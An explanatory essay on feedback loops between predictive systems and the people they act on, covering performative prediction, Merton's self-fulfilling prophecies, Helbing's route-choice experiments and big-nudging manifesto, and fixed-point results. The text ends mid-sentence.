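# Feedback loops between predictive AI systems and the people they act on, and the expertise needed to manage them

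## How a prediction about people returns to the system that made it

A predictive system is a model that estimates an unknown or future fact about a person or place, together with the decisions an institution bases on its estimates. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will return soon after discharge, police forces to choose where to patrol, and video platforms to choose what to show each visitor next. These decisions change what people can afford, where officers look and what viewers watch. The institution records the results and uses them to build the next version of the model. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the people or records that supply its later inputs.

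Economists and sociologists were debating such loops, in published forecasts and rumours, long before lenders scored applicants by computer. The idea entered machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples, only recently. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that the standard theory of machine learning assumes predictions cannot change the source of the data. That assumption usually fails for predictions about people.

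### One loan, followed round

A lender starts with records of past loans. Each record holds some features of the borrower (income, existing debts, payment history) and whether the loan was repaid or defaulted on. The lender trains a model on these records, adjusting it until its estimates fit the outcomes as closely as possible. When a new person applies, the model uses her features to produce a score, which is the estimated probability that she will default. The lender offers the ordinary interest rate if the score is low, charges a higher rate if it is higher, and refuses the loan if it is very high.

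Suppose she gets the more expensive loan. The higher monthly payment makes it more likely that a lost job or a broken car will push her into default. If she defaults, her file becomes another example of a borrower with her features defaulting, and the lender refits the model on data that include it. The file doesn't show how much of the default came from her finances and how much from the interest rate. Unless someone has taken care to separate the two, the next applicant who resembles her gets a worse score.

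*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this lender to introduce a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. The paper argues that a model can be well calibrated on old loans, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still be wrong about the loans the bank makes by following it. The example is a simplified illustration, and only field data can show how much a higher rate increases the risk of default.

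A weather service follows much the same routine of records, model, forecast and new records. A forecast of rain may lead people to take umbrellas, but it does not alter the rain. The next day's measurements therefore test the forecast alone, whereas the lender's next records test the model and the lender's own pricing together. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, names weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less common. It also mentions climate forecasts, which can inform policies that later change the climate. Feedback is therefore possible in natural systems too, when people who act on a forecast can change what it predicts.

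Comparing the lender's new files with the old ones would reveal a distribution shift, a change in the population or its behaviour that makes new data differ from the training data. Some shifts have outside causes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients regardless of what software the hospital uses. Other shifts come from decisions based on the model's output, as with the more expensive loans. The usual response to both is retraining, which means fitting the model again on data gathered since it went into use. This is sensible when the cause is outside the system, because it updates the model to reflect the change. When the system itself caused the shift, the retrained model leads to new decisions, which change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues write that practitioners often come to see retraining as a cat-and-mouse game with a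 moving target.

### Amplifying and damping feedback

Amplifying feedback enlarges a deviation, and damping feedback reduces it. In a hypothetical example of amplification, a recession permanently adds one percentage point to a lender's default rate. The lender retrains its model every year on the previous year's loans and raises its prices in step with predicted defaults. The higher prices cause another half point of actual default for each extra point predicted. The default rate is 1 point above its old level in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it settles at 2 points above, twice the recession's direct effect.

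If the same lender responds to a high score with a smaller loan and an easier repayment schedule, so that each point of predicted default lowers actual default by half a point, the excess goes from 1 point to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and eventually settles at two thirds of a point.

Engineers call amplifying feedback positive and damping feedback negative, which are easily confused with good and bad. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that called a loop "negative" in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending. The loop is harmful, but engineers would call it positive because it is amplifying.

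The sign of the loop also doesn't determine whether the system settles. In the invented case, the amplifying loop settled at 2 points. If the lender's easier terms removed 1.5 points for every point predicted, the damping loop would overshoot, and the excess would run 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, with the swings growing every year. Pagan and colleagues note more generally that amplifying loops can be stable and damping loops unstable. They prefer to ask whether the whole system converges, and whether anyone would want the state it converges to.

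### Forecasts that spoil themselves and rumours that come true

The oldest worry about this kind of feedback concerned economic forecasts. In 1928 the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, published a book arguing that reliable business forecasting was impossible in principle because businesses read forecasts and act on them. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Walter Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to outguess Professor Moriarty, who is trying to outguess Holmes. The chain of guesses gets worse when more than two people are involved. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he stressed that forecasts of natural events do not have this problem.

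People can react to a forecast without making it false, so Morgenstern's argument proves less than he wanted. In 1954, three economists showed that, under a mild condition, at least one possible forecast would come true if published, even after everyone had responded to it. People's reactions may also push the outcome towards the prediction.

The American sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with nature, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect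 its orbit.

Merton's main application of the self-fulfilling prophecy was to race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left those workers with few other ways to get a job, so many of them did break strikes, which the unionists could then cite as evidence. To show that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. The record of strikebreaking was accurate, but the unionists drew the wrong conclusion from it because their own policy had helped produce it. A lender's records of defaults can mislead in the same way when its own decisions helped cause the defaults.

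Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, narrows the definition with two conditions. The belief must cause behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that the belief only reflected how things already were. The first condition is met only if a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A teacher's high expectations, for example, are self-fulfilling only if the same pupil would have done worse with a teacher who expected little. The second condition excludes a lender who knows that expensive loans cause defaults and sets its prices accordingly, although the borrower is no better off.

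Writers on machine learning mostly drop the second condition. They call a prediction self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely, whatever anyone believes about the cause. Merton mentions self-defeating predictions in a footnote, where he calls them "suicidal prophecy". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both kinds. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a navigation service announces that a road is quiet, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

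Hospitals make both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions, and they often make the first kind in order to prevent the predicted outcome. In one of Fybish and Susnjak's two running examples, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction is wrong because the system worked. If the hospital retrained the model on such records without accounting for the follow-up care, the new model would rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital might then withdraw the care that kept them out. In the other example, a model gives a patient a high probability of death, the clinicians switch from life-saving treatment to comfort care, and the patient dies. The death counts as a correct prediction even if treatment would have saved the patient.

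### Five places where a decision can re-enter

A prediction may fulfil itself once and leave no trace in any later model. For a loop to exist there has to be a way back in, and Pagan and colleagues sort loops by where that way back lies. They divide the process into stages. A person comes forward from some population. That person has real characteristics, such as the ability to repay, which nobody observes directly. The institution measures certain features that stand in for them, and later it records an outcome. Features and outcomes together form the data that train the model, and the model's prediction informs the decision. The decision can act back on any stage except the prediction itself, which only applies the fitted model to a new case. That gives five loops:

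- In a sampling loop the decision changes who comes forward. Speech-recognition products work less well for people with non-native accents, some of those people stop using them, and later training data come increasingly from native speakers.
- In an individual loop the decision changes the person's real characteristics. A news service that keeps recommending one kind of article may shift its reader's political opinions.
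- In a feature loop the decision changes the measurement, whether or not it changes the person. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, which an applicant refused the same loan had no chance to earn.
- In an outcome loop the decision changes the result before anyone records it, as when the dearer loan brings on the default.
- In a model loop the decision determines which cases enter the training data. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them.

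Sometimes a decision leads people to deliberately try to get a better one, for instance when an applicant opens extra credit lines to raise a score. Pagan and colleagues call these feedback loops adversarial, without implying malice. They checked their scheme against 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions and could classify every example, though they acknowledge that some stages could be divided further.

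Lending can show all five loops at once, and the classification is useful here because the right remedy depends on which loop is at work. Scores for applicants from one district might worsen steadily after a lender adopts its model. If high interest rates are causing the defaults, the lender needs to change the terms of the loans, since more data gathered under the old terms will only confirm the old scores. If credit scores have fallen while people's ability to repay has not, the lender needs a better measurement. If it has approved so few loans there that it has hardly any outcomes to learn from, it needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse. If the reliable borrowers have stopped applying, the lender cannot bring them back by analyzing the people who still apply.

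The hardest case is when years of refusals and expensive credit have left residents less able to repay. The data are then accurate, but they reflect the damage done by earlier decisions, and a better model would reflect that damage more closely. Pagan and colleagues class this as historical bias, an inequality in people's actual circumstances. They distinguish it from measurement bias, in which the recorded features or outcomes are poor proxies for the real characteristic, and from representation bias, in which the data leave out part of the population.

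Two kinds of loop can also produce nearly the same data. Suppose users click more often on a type of video after a platform starts promoting it. The promotion may have changed their tastes, which is an individual loop, or it may have put the video where they are more likely to click, which is an outcome loop. If it is an outcome loop, the extra clicks should stop when the promotion stops, but ending the promotion does not immediately reverse a change in taste. Loops also differ in timing. An outcome loop acts immediately, whereas the effect of people drifting away from a service appears in the data only later, so a short trial could detect the first and miss the second. Researchers also blur these distinctions. Pagan and colleagues note that in many papers, researchers model a change in people's real qualifications when they mean a change in the measured features.

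### What the loops did in simulation

To compare the loops, Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system, software that chooses what each user sees. It had 1,000 users in two groups and a single video to recommend or withhold. Each user had a true interest in the video between 0 and 1, and the system estimated the chance of a click from the user's past clicks. It recommended the video when that estimate exceeded one half, and it retrained after every round. In four of the five runs, average interest was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. In the feature run, both groups averaged 0.5, but group 2's interest was understated by 0.2 at the start.

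| Loop | What the decision did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who got no recommendation left; the larger a group's share, the likelier it was to supply the replacement | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there |
| Individual | Each decision pulled the user's interest towards it | Interests polarised, very high in group 1 and very low in group 2 |
| Feature | Each recommendation yielded a fresh, accurate reading of interest | The understatement of group 2's interest had gone by 50,000 steps |
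| Model | Only recommended cases entered the training data | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and much more slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | A recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and its absence lowered it by as much | Estimates drifted from true interest by about 0.2, upwards for group 1 and downwards for group 2 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The individual run reinforced a gap between the groups, and the feature run removed an error. The model run comes closest to perpetuating bias, since group 2 waited so long for accurate predictions. The sampling and outcome runs fit none of these three descriptions well. In both, the loop itself produced the bias they ended with, so an audit on launch day would have found nothing wrong.

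Each of these results follows fairly directly from a modelling choice. Interests polarised because the simulation assumed that every decision strengthens the opinion it matches, and they might not have if users had grown tired of the video. The feature loop corrected its error because every new reading was accurate. If the new readings had understated group 2's interest by the same 0.2, nothing would have reduced the error. The runs show that a loop can do each of these things, but not how often loops do them in real lending, hiring or policing. A manager who hopes that retraining will remove a known bias would first have to show that the new data do not contain the same bias.

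## Helbing and colleagues on feedback between information systems and society

Dirk Helbing, now professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, came to this subject through road traffic. In 2002 he worked at an institute for economics and traffic in Dresden, where he applied methods from physics to congestion. Drivers act on the forecasts they hear, so traffic forecasters face the same problem that Morgenstern saw in business forecasting. Over the next quarter-century Helbing and a changing group of co-authors extended the idea from drivers to voters and then to whole societies. Their evidence is strongest for their most modest claims, which are about behavior in laboratory experiments.

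### Nine players and two roads

In 2002 Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, in *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, reported experiments in which nine people at linked computers chose over and over between two alternatives, which stood for two roads. The players could not talk to each other, and they did not know that an alternative paid less the more people chose it. With n₁ players on road 1 and n₂ on road 2, the payoffs were:

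P₁ = 34 − 4n₁ for each player on road 1

P₂ = 28 − 6n₂ for each player on road 2

With six players on road 1 and three on road 2, everyone earns 10 points. This split is the "user equilibrium", meaning that no player can gain by switching roads alone. A player who moved to road 2 would be the fourth there and earn 4, and one who moved to road 1 would be the seventh there and earn 6. The split also gives the group its highest total, 90 points, so in this game the players' individual interests match the group's.

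An earlier experiment by Michael Schreckenberg, Reinhard Selten and others had found that groups came close to the equilibrium on average, but that players kept switching. To find out why, Helbing and colleagues ran the game for longer and, every 500 rounds, changed what the players saw.

| What each player saw after a round | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Fixed | More switching and lower payoffs than with either of the next two displays |
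| Payoffs on both roads, as in a radio traffic report | Fixed | Less switching, higher payoffs |
| Own payoff, and what the other road would have paid with one more player on it | Fixed | Payoffs rose about three times as much as with the radio-style display |
| The same | Changing | Switching went back up to about the radio-style level |
| The same, plus a personal recommendation | Changing | Least overreaction of all |

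The third display worked well because it showed players the effect of their own move. At the equilibrium, the radio-style display shows 10 points on both roads, so moving looks harmless. The third display shows a player on road 1 that they would have earned only 4 points on the other road. With that display, even the lowest-earning player earned more than the highest-earning player had when each saw only their own payoff.

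Players still did not settle completely. Calm stretches ended in bursts of switching. A burst can start when, for example, one player leaves road 1 out of curiosity. Each player on road 1 then earns 14 and each player on road 2 earns 4, and the four players on road 2 learn that they would have earned 10 on road 1. If one of them moves, the group is back in balance. If all four move, everyone earns −2. If three move, the one who stayed behind earns 22, which helps explain why some players benefited from the bursts. Helbing and colleagues called switches beyond the number needed "overreaction". The calm stretches grew longer as players learned, but this took hundreds of rounds, and the researchers expected larger groups to need even more.

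For the last two displays, the experimenters kept raising and lowering the payoff on road 1, so that the balanced number of players there moved between seven and two. They advised exactly as many players to switch as the next balance required, and advised the rest to stay. This nearly cancelled the effect of the changing conditions. According to the paper, losses from volatile decisions fell by a factor of three or more.

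Players followed about 92% of the recommendations to stay. They were less willing to switch when told to, which was reasonable because those who switched earned less on average than those who stayed. Their willingness also depended on how reliable the advice had been. This created an amplifying loop in which less accurate advice led fewer players to comply, and the lower compliance made the advice even less accurate. In another version, players had to pay for recommendations. Few bought them, so the recommendations became less reliable and the whole group did worse.

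The paper's answer was to build people's reactions into the advice. Take a hypothetical 900 drivers, with 500 on road 1 when there should be 600. The obvious step is to tell 100 of the 400 drivers on road 2 to switch. If only half of those told to switch do so, and 8% of those told to stay switch anyway, road 1 gains 50 + 24 drivers and loses 40, for a net gain of 34. To gain 100, the service has to send the message to m drivers on road 2, where

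0.5m + 0.08(400 − m) − 40 = 100

This gives m of about 257. Compliance changes, so the service would re-estimate it after every round, weighting the latest observation by one tenth and the old estimate by nine tenths. This is a simple form of retraining. If it works, the forecast comes true after everyone has reacted to it, which the three economists had shown in 1954 to be possible in principle. The recommendations in the experiment assumed that everyone would comply, so the corrected version was a proposal rather than a result.

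At first the same nine people went through all five displays in turn, which mixed the effect of the display with the effect of practice. The experimenters then ran single displays with new players and got consistent results, so the comparison between displays is fairly convincing for small groups with quick, clear payoffs. Helbing and colleagues had much broader ambitions, suggesting that similar guidance might one day help politicians stabilize markets and reduce unemployment. They also expected that within a decade, by 2012, a theory of "elementary" human interactions would let researchers derive social patterns much as physicists derive the properties of matter. No such theory has appeared.

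### When people see each other's answers

The road players did best as a group when they each behaved differently. If all nine had followed the same rule, they would have crowded onto one road and then the other. Helbing's later work relies heavily on a related idea, that a group judges well when its members make different mistakes.

In the classic example, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected nearly 800 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that the median was close to the truth. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If 100 people each have a typical error of 10 kilograms, and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 1 kilogram. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, because people read the same newspaper or copy each other, that rises to about 4.6 kilograms, and adding more people hardly reduces it.

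Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested how people respond to seeing others' estimates. They asked 144 participants factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some participants saw the average of the group's answers, others saw every individual answer, and a control group saw neither. When participants saw others' answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's collective error did not improve. The correct answer more often fell near the edge of the group's range or outside it, and participants became more confident without becoming more accurate.

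This experiment's result is weaker than the claim people often cite it for, that social influence makes crowds stupid. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the average doesn't change but the spread halves. The crowd's answer is as good as before, but anyone relying on it loses the warning that wide disagreement gave. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in groups that start out biased. After people have seen the common answers, their estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value, and the group appears to agree.

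Later work on social influence has found mixed effects. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites studies in which social information made group estimates worse, and others in which learning from each other let groups outperform their best individual members. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends on both how centralized the influence is and how the initial estimates are distributed, in combination. When everyone copies one person, the group's estimate can improve if its initial average was far off, but can get much worse if that average was good. Independence therefore isn't a requirement for collective intelligence, although Helbing and his co-authors treated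 it as one.

### The argument about big nudging

By 2015 Helbing had turned against the idea of steering society from a control room. *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, which appeared in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and then in *Scientific American*, is a manifesto by Helbing and eight co-authors, including the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the lawyer and data expert Yvonne Hofstetter. It includes short essays by several of them.

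Hofstetter's argument begins with Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, in the 1940s. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again to check whether this worked. Some researchers soon hoped to control economies in the same way but lacked the technology. Hofstetter argues that digital services now provide it. A program records what a person does, estimates her present state, and computes a stimulus that should move her towards a state the operator prefers. It then uses her clicks and comments to measure how she responded.

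Commercial services started with personalized suggestions based on people's searches, purchases, movements and social contacts. According to the manifesto, these suggestions can fit so well that people experience the resulting decisions as their own. Governments meanwhile took up nudging, arranging choices so that people tend to pick the option the government prefers, without forbidding the others. The manifesto calls the combination of nudging and big data "big nudging". An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at the front of a canteen, is the same for everyone, while big nudging would choose a different message for each person according to what has worked on them before.

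Helbing and colleagues then propose how this could harm society even if nobody intends it. People notice and resist suggestions that do not suit them, so a manipulator who wants to go unnoticed has to tailor them to each person. Helbing and colleagues call this the resonance effect. Tailored suggestions repeat what a person already tends to think, which strengthens the tendency. People end up hearing their own opinions back, groups lose the ability to understand each other, and compromise becomes difficult. Pagan and colleagues would classify this as an individual loop.

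Helbing and his co-authors argue in the manifesto that collective intelligence works only if people search for information and make decisions independently. If the same few systems guide everyone, people's mistakes become correlated, as in the ox example, and society loses ideas that it might need later. They compare social diversity, or "sociodiversity," to biodiversity and argue that it helps a society cope with unexpected shocks.

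Finally, the harm is slow to appear and hard to undo. Tailored suggestions stay close to what people already believe, so they can shift opinion on a large scale only gradually. An operator who waits to see damage, such as growing hostility to a minority, would correct the system too late, because the change would already be difficult to reverse.

All this could happen even under a well-intentioned government. Helbing and colleagues argue in the manifesto that nobody can say what a society should optimize, since goals such as income, sustainability, peace and life expectancy can conflict, and people often learn only afterwards which choice was better. They add that society's complexity grows faster than the volume of data, which grows faster than the capacity to process it. A central planner would therefore fall further behind every year, no matter how good the computers were.

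Two of these steps are in tension. The resonance effect produces groups that differ more and more, while in the argument about diversity, people become more alike. Both can be true if opinions converge within each group and diverge between groups, but then the consequences are different, because a society with two hostile camps has lost the ability to compromise yet may still contain two quite different ideas about what to do. The claim that attempts to optimize opinion are "doomed to fail" is also in tension with the claim that whoever controls the technology can win elections. On a charitable reading, a manipulator might achieve something narrow, like an election result, and still be unable to manage the wider effects.

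### How much of the argument rests on evidence

The manifesto proposes a mechanism for polarization and cites the growing distance between Democrats and Republicans in the United States as an example. That distance has many possible causes, and the example doesn't show which are responsible. Field studies have since directly tested how recommendations affect opinion, with mixed results.

The collection's best evidence of manipulation is in Gigerenzer's essay, which describes an experiment around India's 2014 election. Undecided voters looked up three candidates in a search engine, and the researchers had secretly arranged the results so that one candidate's positive pages came first. Gigerenzer gives an estimate that such procedures raise a candidate's share of undecided voters by 20 percentage points. Even if that estimate is right, the experiment supports only part of the argument. Everyone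 in a group saw results that favoured the same candidate, so the effect came from ranking and didn't require personal data, tailoring or feedback from earlier choices.

Other examples are weaker. The manifesto says it was fortunate that more people did not comply with Germany's 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign, because some recipients developed narcolepsy. This side effect was rare, and whether the campaign was a mistake depends on how much illness the vaccine prevented. Helbing's own essay in the collection says that 90 countries use nudging and that climate change, terrorism and cybercrime have nevertheless got worse. Hardly any of those nudges were aimed at these problems, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. He also argues that 60% of results in psychology cannot be reproduced, so interventions based on them may well do harm. That is a good reason to distrust a nudging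 programme, but an equally good reason to doubt that it could control anybody.

Several of the manifesto's forecasts have come due:

- It said that every Chinese citizen would, according to recent reports, receive a "Citizen Score" governing loans, jobs and travel visas. China went on to build blacklists, company records and local trial schemes, which restrict people's lives in serious ways, but no single national score of that kind.
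- It expected the volume of data to double every 12 hours within about ten years. Sixty doublings in a month would multiply the world's data by more than a billion billion, so this cannot have happened.
- It predicted 150 billion networked sensors over the same period, which is hard to check because one phone contains many sensors and people count them differently.
- It put the date at which computers would surpass people in almost all areas between 2020 and 2060, which leaves 34 years to run.

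In each of the failed forecasts, Helbing and his co-authors assumed that a trend or plan would continue without meeting resistance, even though they were writing about feedback.

### Are people that easy to steer?

The manifesto arguably overstates how controllable people are. Helbing and colleagues write that people are "being remotely controlled ever more successfully", but elsewhere concede that "manipulative technologies are only partly effective". This concession weakens their argument more for some harms than for others.

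A campaign can sway an election with very little control over any individual. Suppose that 100,000 voters are undecided and tailored messages win over 2% of them. The campaign gains 2,000 votes, and the margin shifts by 4,000 if those people would otherwise have voted for the other candidate. That matters only in a close race. Running a society by remote control would require something like reliable influence over most people on most questions, and nothing in the collection shows that anyone has it.

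Part of the confusion comes from treating prediction as control. Predictions can have a high success rate because people follow routines. Anyone who predicts that a commuter will go to work tomorrow will be right on most weekdays without being able to make her do anything else. *Those who surrender freedom for security will not have*, an article from May 2015, says that companies trying to predict individual behaviour seem to succeed in more than 90% of cases. It also describes the common belief that this would eventually make the course of society predictable and controllable.

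The polarization argument depends on whether the effects of repeated suggestions accumulate. If each round of tailored content shifts a person's opinion slightly and the effect lasts, the shifts add up. If the effect fades, or if each round produces only a fraction of the previous shift, the total stays limited, as the lender's defaults did after the recession. In the manifesto, Helbing and colleagues assume that the effects accumulate but give no figure for how fast.

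The road experiments also suggest that people are hard to mislead under certain conditions. Helbing and colleagues deliberately put errors into the recommendations, at one stage aiming for one player too many on road 1 and at another for two too few. Players followed the advice only as far as it helped them, and the group stayed close to equilibrium. The researchers also expected that drivers would notice if a service guided them towards the best result for traffic as a whole to their own disadvantage, and would then stop complying, so guidance that conflicted with people's interests would gradually lose its influence.

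Those players, however, saw their points after every round and could compare the advice with the result hundreds of times. A person who has read slanted news for a year gets no such feedback, and may never find out what she would have believed otherwise. Resistance to steering probably depends on whether people can see the harm from following bad advice, so the danger is greater for political opinions than for road traffic. It is also harder to measure, because researchers don't know what the reader would have believed either.

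Hofstetter suggests that people could resist more simply by no longer responding. A controller that gets no reaction cannot learn what works. She admits that this may become impossible as digital services become harder to avoid.

### Over-reliance on prediction

*Revisiting Big Data Optimism* (Mahajan and Helbing, 2025), the most recent text in the series, replaces the earlier language of remote control with a more ordinary worry that institutions will trust predictions more than they should. It argues that institutions introduce big data and AI for efficiency, but that bias, measurement error and overreliance on prediction can make the results unfair and opaque, especially where automated decisions replace human judgment. It also lists effects on power, public trust and the health of institutions.

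Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of that worry. From 2008, Google used counts of flu-related searches to estimate flu levels in the United States before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its official figures. It seemed to work at first. eCampus News (2014) reported that a paper in *Science* then found Google had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, sometimes by a factor of two. Google closed the service on 20 August 2015 (*Algorithmic futures*).

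One underlying problem was that Google assumed a constant relationship between flu and flu searches, although it kept changing its search engine and people kept changing how they used it. This is distribution shift, which Google partly caused. The estimates could go wrong this way even if nobody read them, so there need not have been a feedback loop in the strict sense. There would have been one if, for example, a high estimate had led to alarming news reports that prompted healthy people to search for symptoms. The errors were discovered because the CDC kept counting flu cases independently. People who predict crime or creditworthiness often have no independent count to check their predictions against.

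In a draft chapter for the book *Digital Society*, Helbing called the idea that enough data could solve the world's problems "intriguing." Flu Trends had enormous amounts of data, but more searches of the same kind would not have corrected its error, which came from misinterpreting what a search meant.

In their 2025 abstract, Mahajan and Helbing call for "a more balanced approach" that recognizes both the potential and the limits of big data. In the 2026 abstract of *Revisiting big data optimism*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, they repeat most of the earlier wording but call for "a fundamental reorientation" (Mahajan and Helbing, 2026). They ask for a move away from short-term optimization and towards "systemic resilience" and "participatory oversight", or even joint design of the systems with the people they affect. In the manifesto, resilience meant a society's ability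 to cope with unexpected shocks. An institution that values resilience would accept a somewhat less accurate or less efficient system if it fails less badly when conditions change. Participatory oversight would let the people a system affects help examine and correct it.

### Who should have the controls

The manifesto proposes more specific remedies in ten principles, which include decentralized information systems, transparency, support for diversity and filters that users control. These filters would let a person choose and adjust the rules a service uses to rank what she sees. She could look at the same question through several filters, which would make a hidden attempt to steer her easier to spot. Ernst Hafen, a biologist at ETH Zurich, also proposes that people have a right to a copy of all their personal data, which they could store in cooperatives they own.

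User control would weaken the part of the resonance effect that depends on secrecy, but not necessarily the rest. People who like agreeable news can choose a filter that gives them more of it, and so build their own echo chamber. Helbing and his co-authors would presumably reply that people have a right to do this. That is a fair answer about freedom, but it does not solve the problem of polarization.

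According to the manifesto, distributed, local control is often superior, particularly in systems that are highly variable and hard to predict. Yet in Helbing's own experiments, when the payoffs kept changing, the nine players did best with a central service that had data on everybody's choices. The two positions are compatible because the service had the payoffs and could count the players, who all wanted more points. A government that tries to steer public opinion has none of these advantages. Under fixed payoffs, the players also did very well with better information and no advice, which supports the manifesto's case for informing people rather than directing them.

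Richard Thaler, the economist who did most to popularize nudging, offered satellite navigation as a model nudge. The driver switches it on, chooses the destination and is free to ignore the suggested route. In his essay on big nudging, Helbing agrees that this would be the right approach. But a service can leave each driver free to choose and still send too many drivers down the same road, so individual consent does not settle how the service should treat drivers as a group.

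The role of experts changes over the series. In 2002 the plan was for physicists and economists to work out the right distribution of drivers, while drivers took part mainly by complying or refusing. The manifesto proposes that leading scientific institutions act as trustees of data and algorithms that now escape democratic control, and that anyone with access to sensitive systems follow a kind of Hippocratic oath. It also says that multidisciplinary and culturally diverse teams do better than uniform ones. For any big nudging that goes ahead, Helbing asks for a solid scientific basis, ethical evaluation, and warnings about side effects like those on a medicine leaflet. He would give the people concerned the last word. Frey puts more weight on citizens, through strong local government, online deliberation and referendums. By 2026 Mahajan and Helbing had included participation in the name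 of the oversight they propose, but they still ask designers to draw on complexity science.

Experts and citizens cannot replace each other. Nine players could not have worked out the equilibrium from their own payoffs alone, and a statistician cannot say whether a city should prefer shorter journeys or quieter streets. Whether mixed teams catch more problems is an empirical question, and the manifesto's remark about successful companies is not enough evidence to settle it.

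Gigerenzer would rather teach people to handle digital technology themselves. He compares this "risk literacy" to reading, which people once thought most of the population could not learn. Risk literacy would help people recognize a manipulated ranking, but it would do less for an applicant whom a bank has refused, since she may understand her score and still have no way to change it.

The crowd experiments raise a problem for the proposal for online deliberation. Helbing and his co-authors want platforms on which many people exchange ideas and arrive at better policies, but they also want people to form their judgments independently. Participants who can see which proposals are already popular may converge on them and grow more confident without good reason. Frey's essay contains two partial safeguards. One is an official devil's advocate in every public body, who must produce counter-arguments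 and alternatives to each proposal. The other is to choose at random among the options that survive discussion, so that unconventional ones sometimes win. A platform could also collect everyone's first judgment privately before the discussion opens, to record how much people initially disagreed.

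## The mathematics of predictions that change their own outcome

Helbing's plan to correct travel advice for drivers' reactions relies on a 1954 argument that there is usually some forecast that will still be true after people act on it. Grunberg and Modigliani made this argument about market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon made it about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. But a correct forecast can exist without anyone knowing how to find it or having reason to want it to come true. Most of the later mathematics is about those two problems.

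### Why some forecast comes true

Take a hypothetical school where 20% of pupils drop out if nobody forecasts anything. The school starts to publish a dropout risk θ, the same figure for every pupil, and pupils find it discouraging. Each extra point of published risk adds half a point to the true dropout rate:

R(θ) = 0.2 + 0.5θ

If the school publishes a forecast of 20%, the dropout rate it measured before, 30% of pupils drop out. If it forecasts 70%, the rate is 55%. Only a forecast of 40% comes true, because it is the only solution of θ = 0.2 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast dropout rate.

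The 1954 result covers any continuous response, meaning one in which the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. A response curve shows the outcome each forecast produces, and forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the outcome can't be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100% and the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For several linked quantities, such as the prices of many goods, the economists used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the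 same idea to more dimensions.

Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster who wants to use this result has to know the response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose only half the pupils take the school's figure seriously, so the response is 0.2 + 0.25θ. The forecast that comes true is now 26.7%. If the school expected full belief and published 40%, it would see 30% drop out. Jordan (1980) found a more basic limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In his model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

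### From one number to a model

A lender or a hospital gives different people different predictions, and its decisions can change people's features as well as their outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues therefore let θ stand for all the numbers that define a model, such as the weight it puts on income. When an institution uses model θ, it gets a population with a certain mix of features and outcomes, which they write as D(θ). A loss function scores each prediction against what happened, with lower scores for better predictions. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when the institution uses model φ. The main ideas then take a line each:

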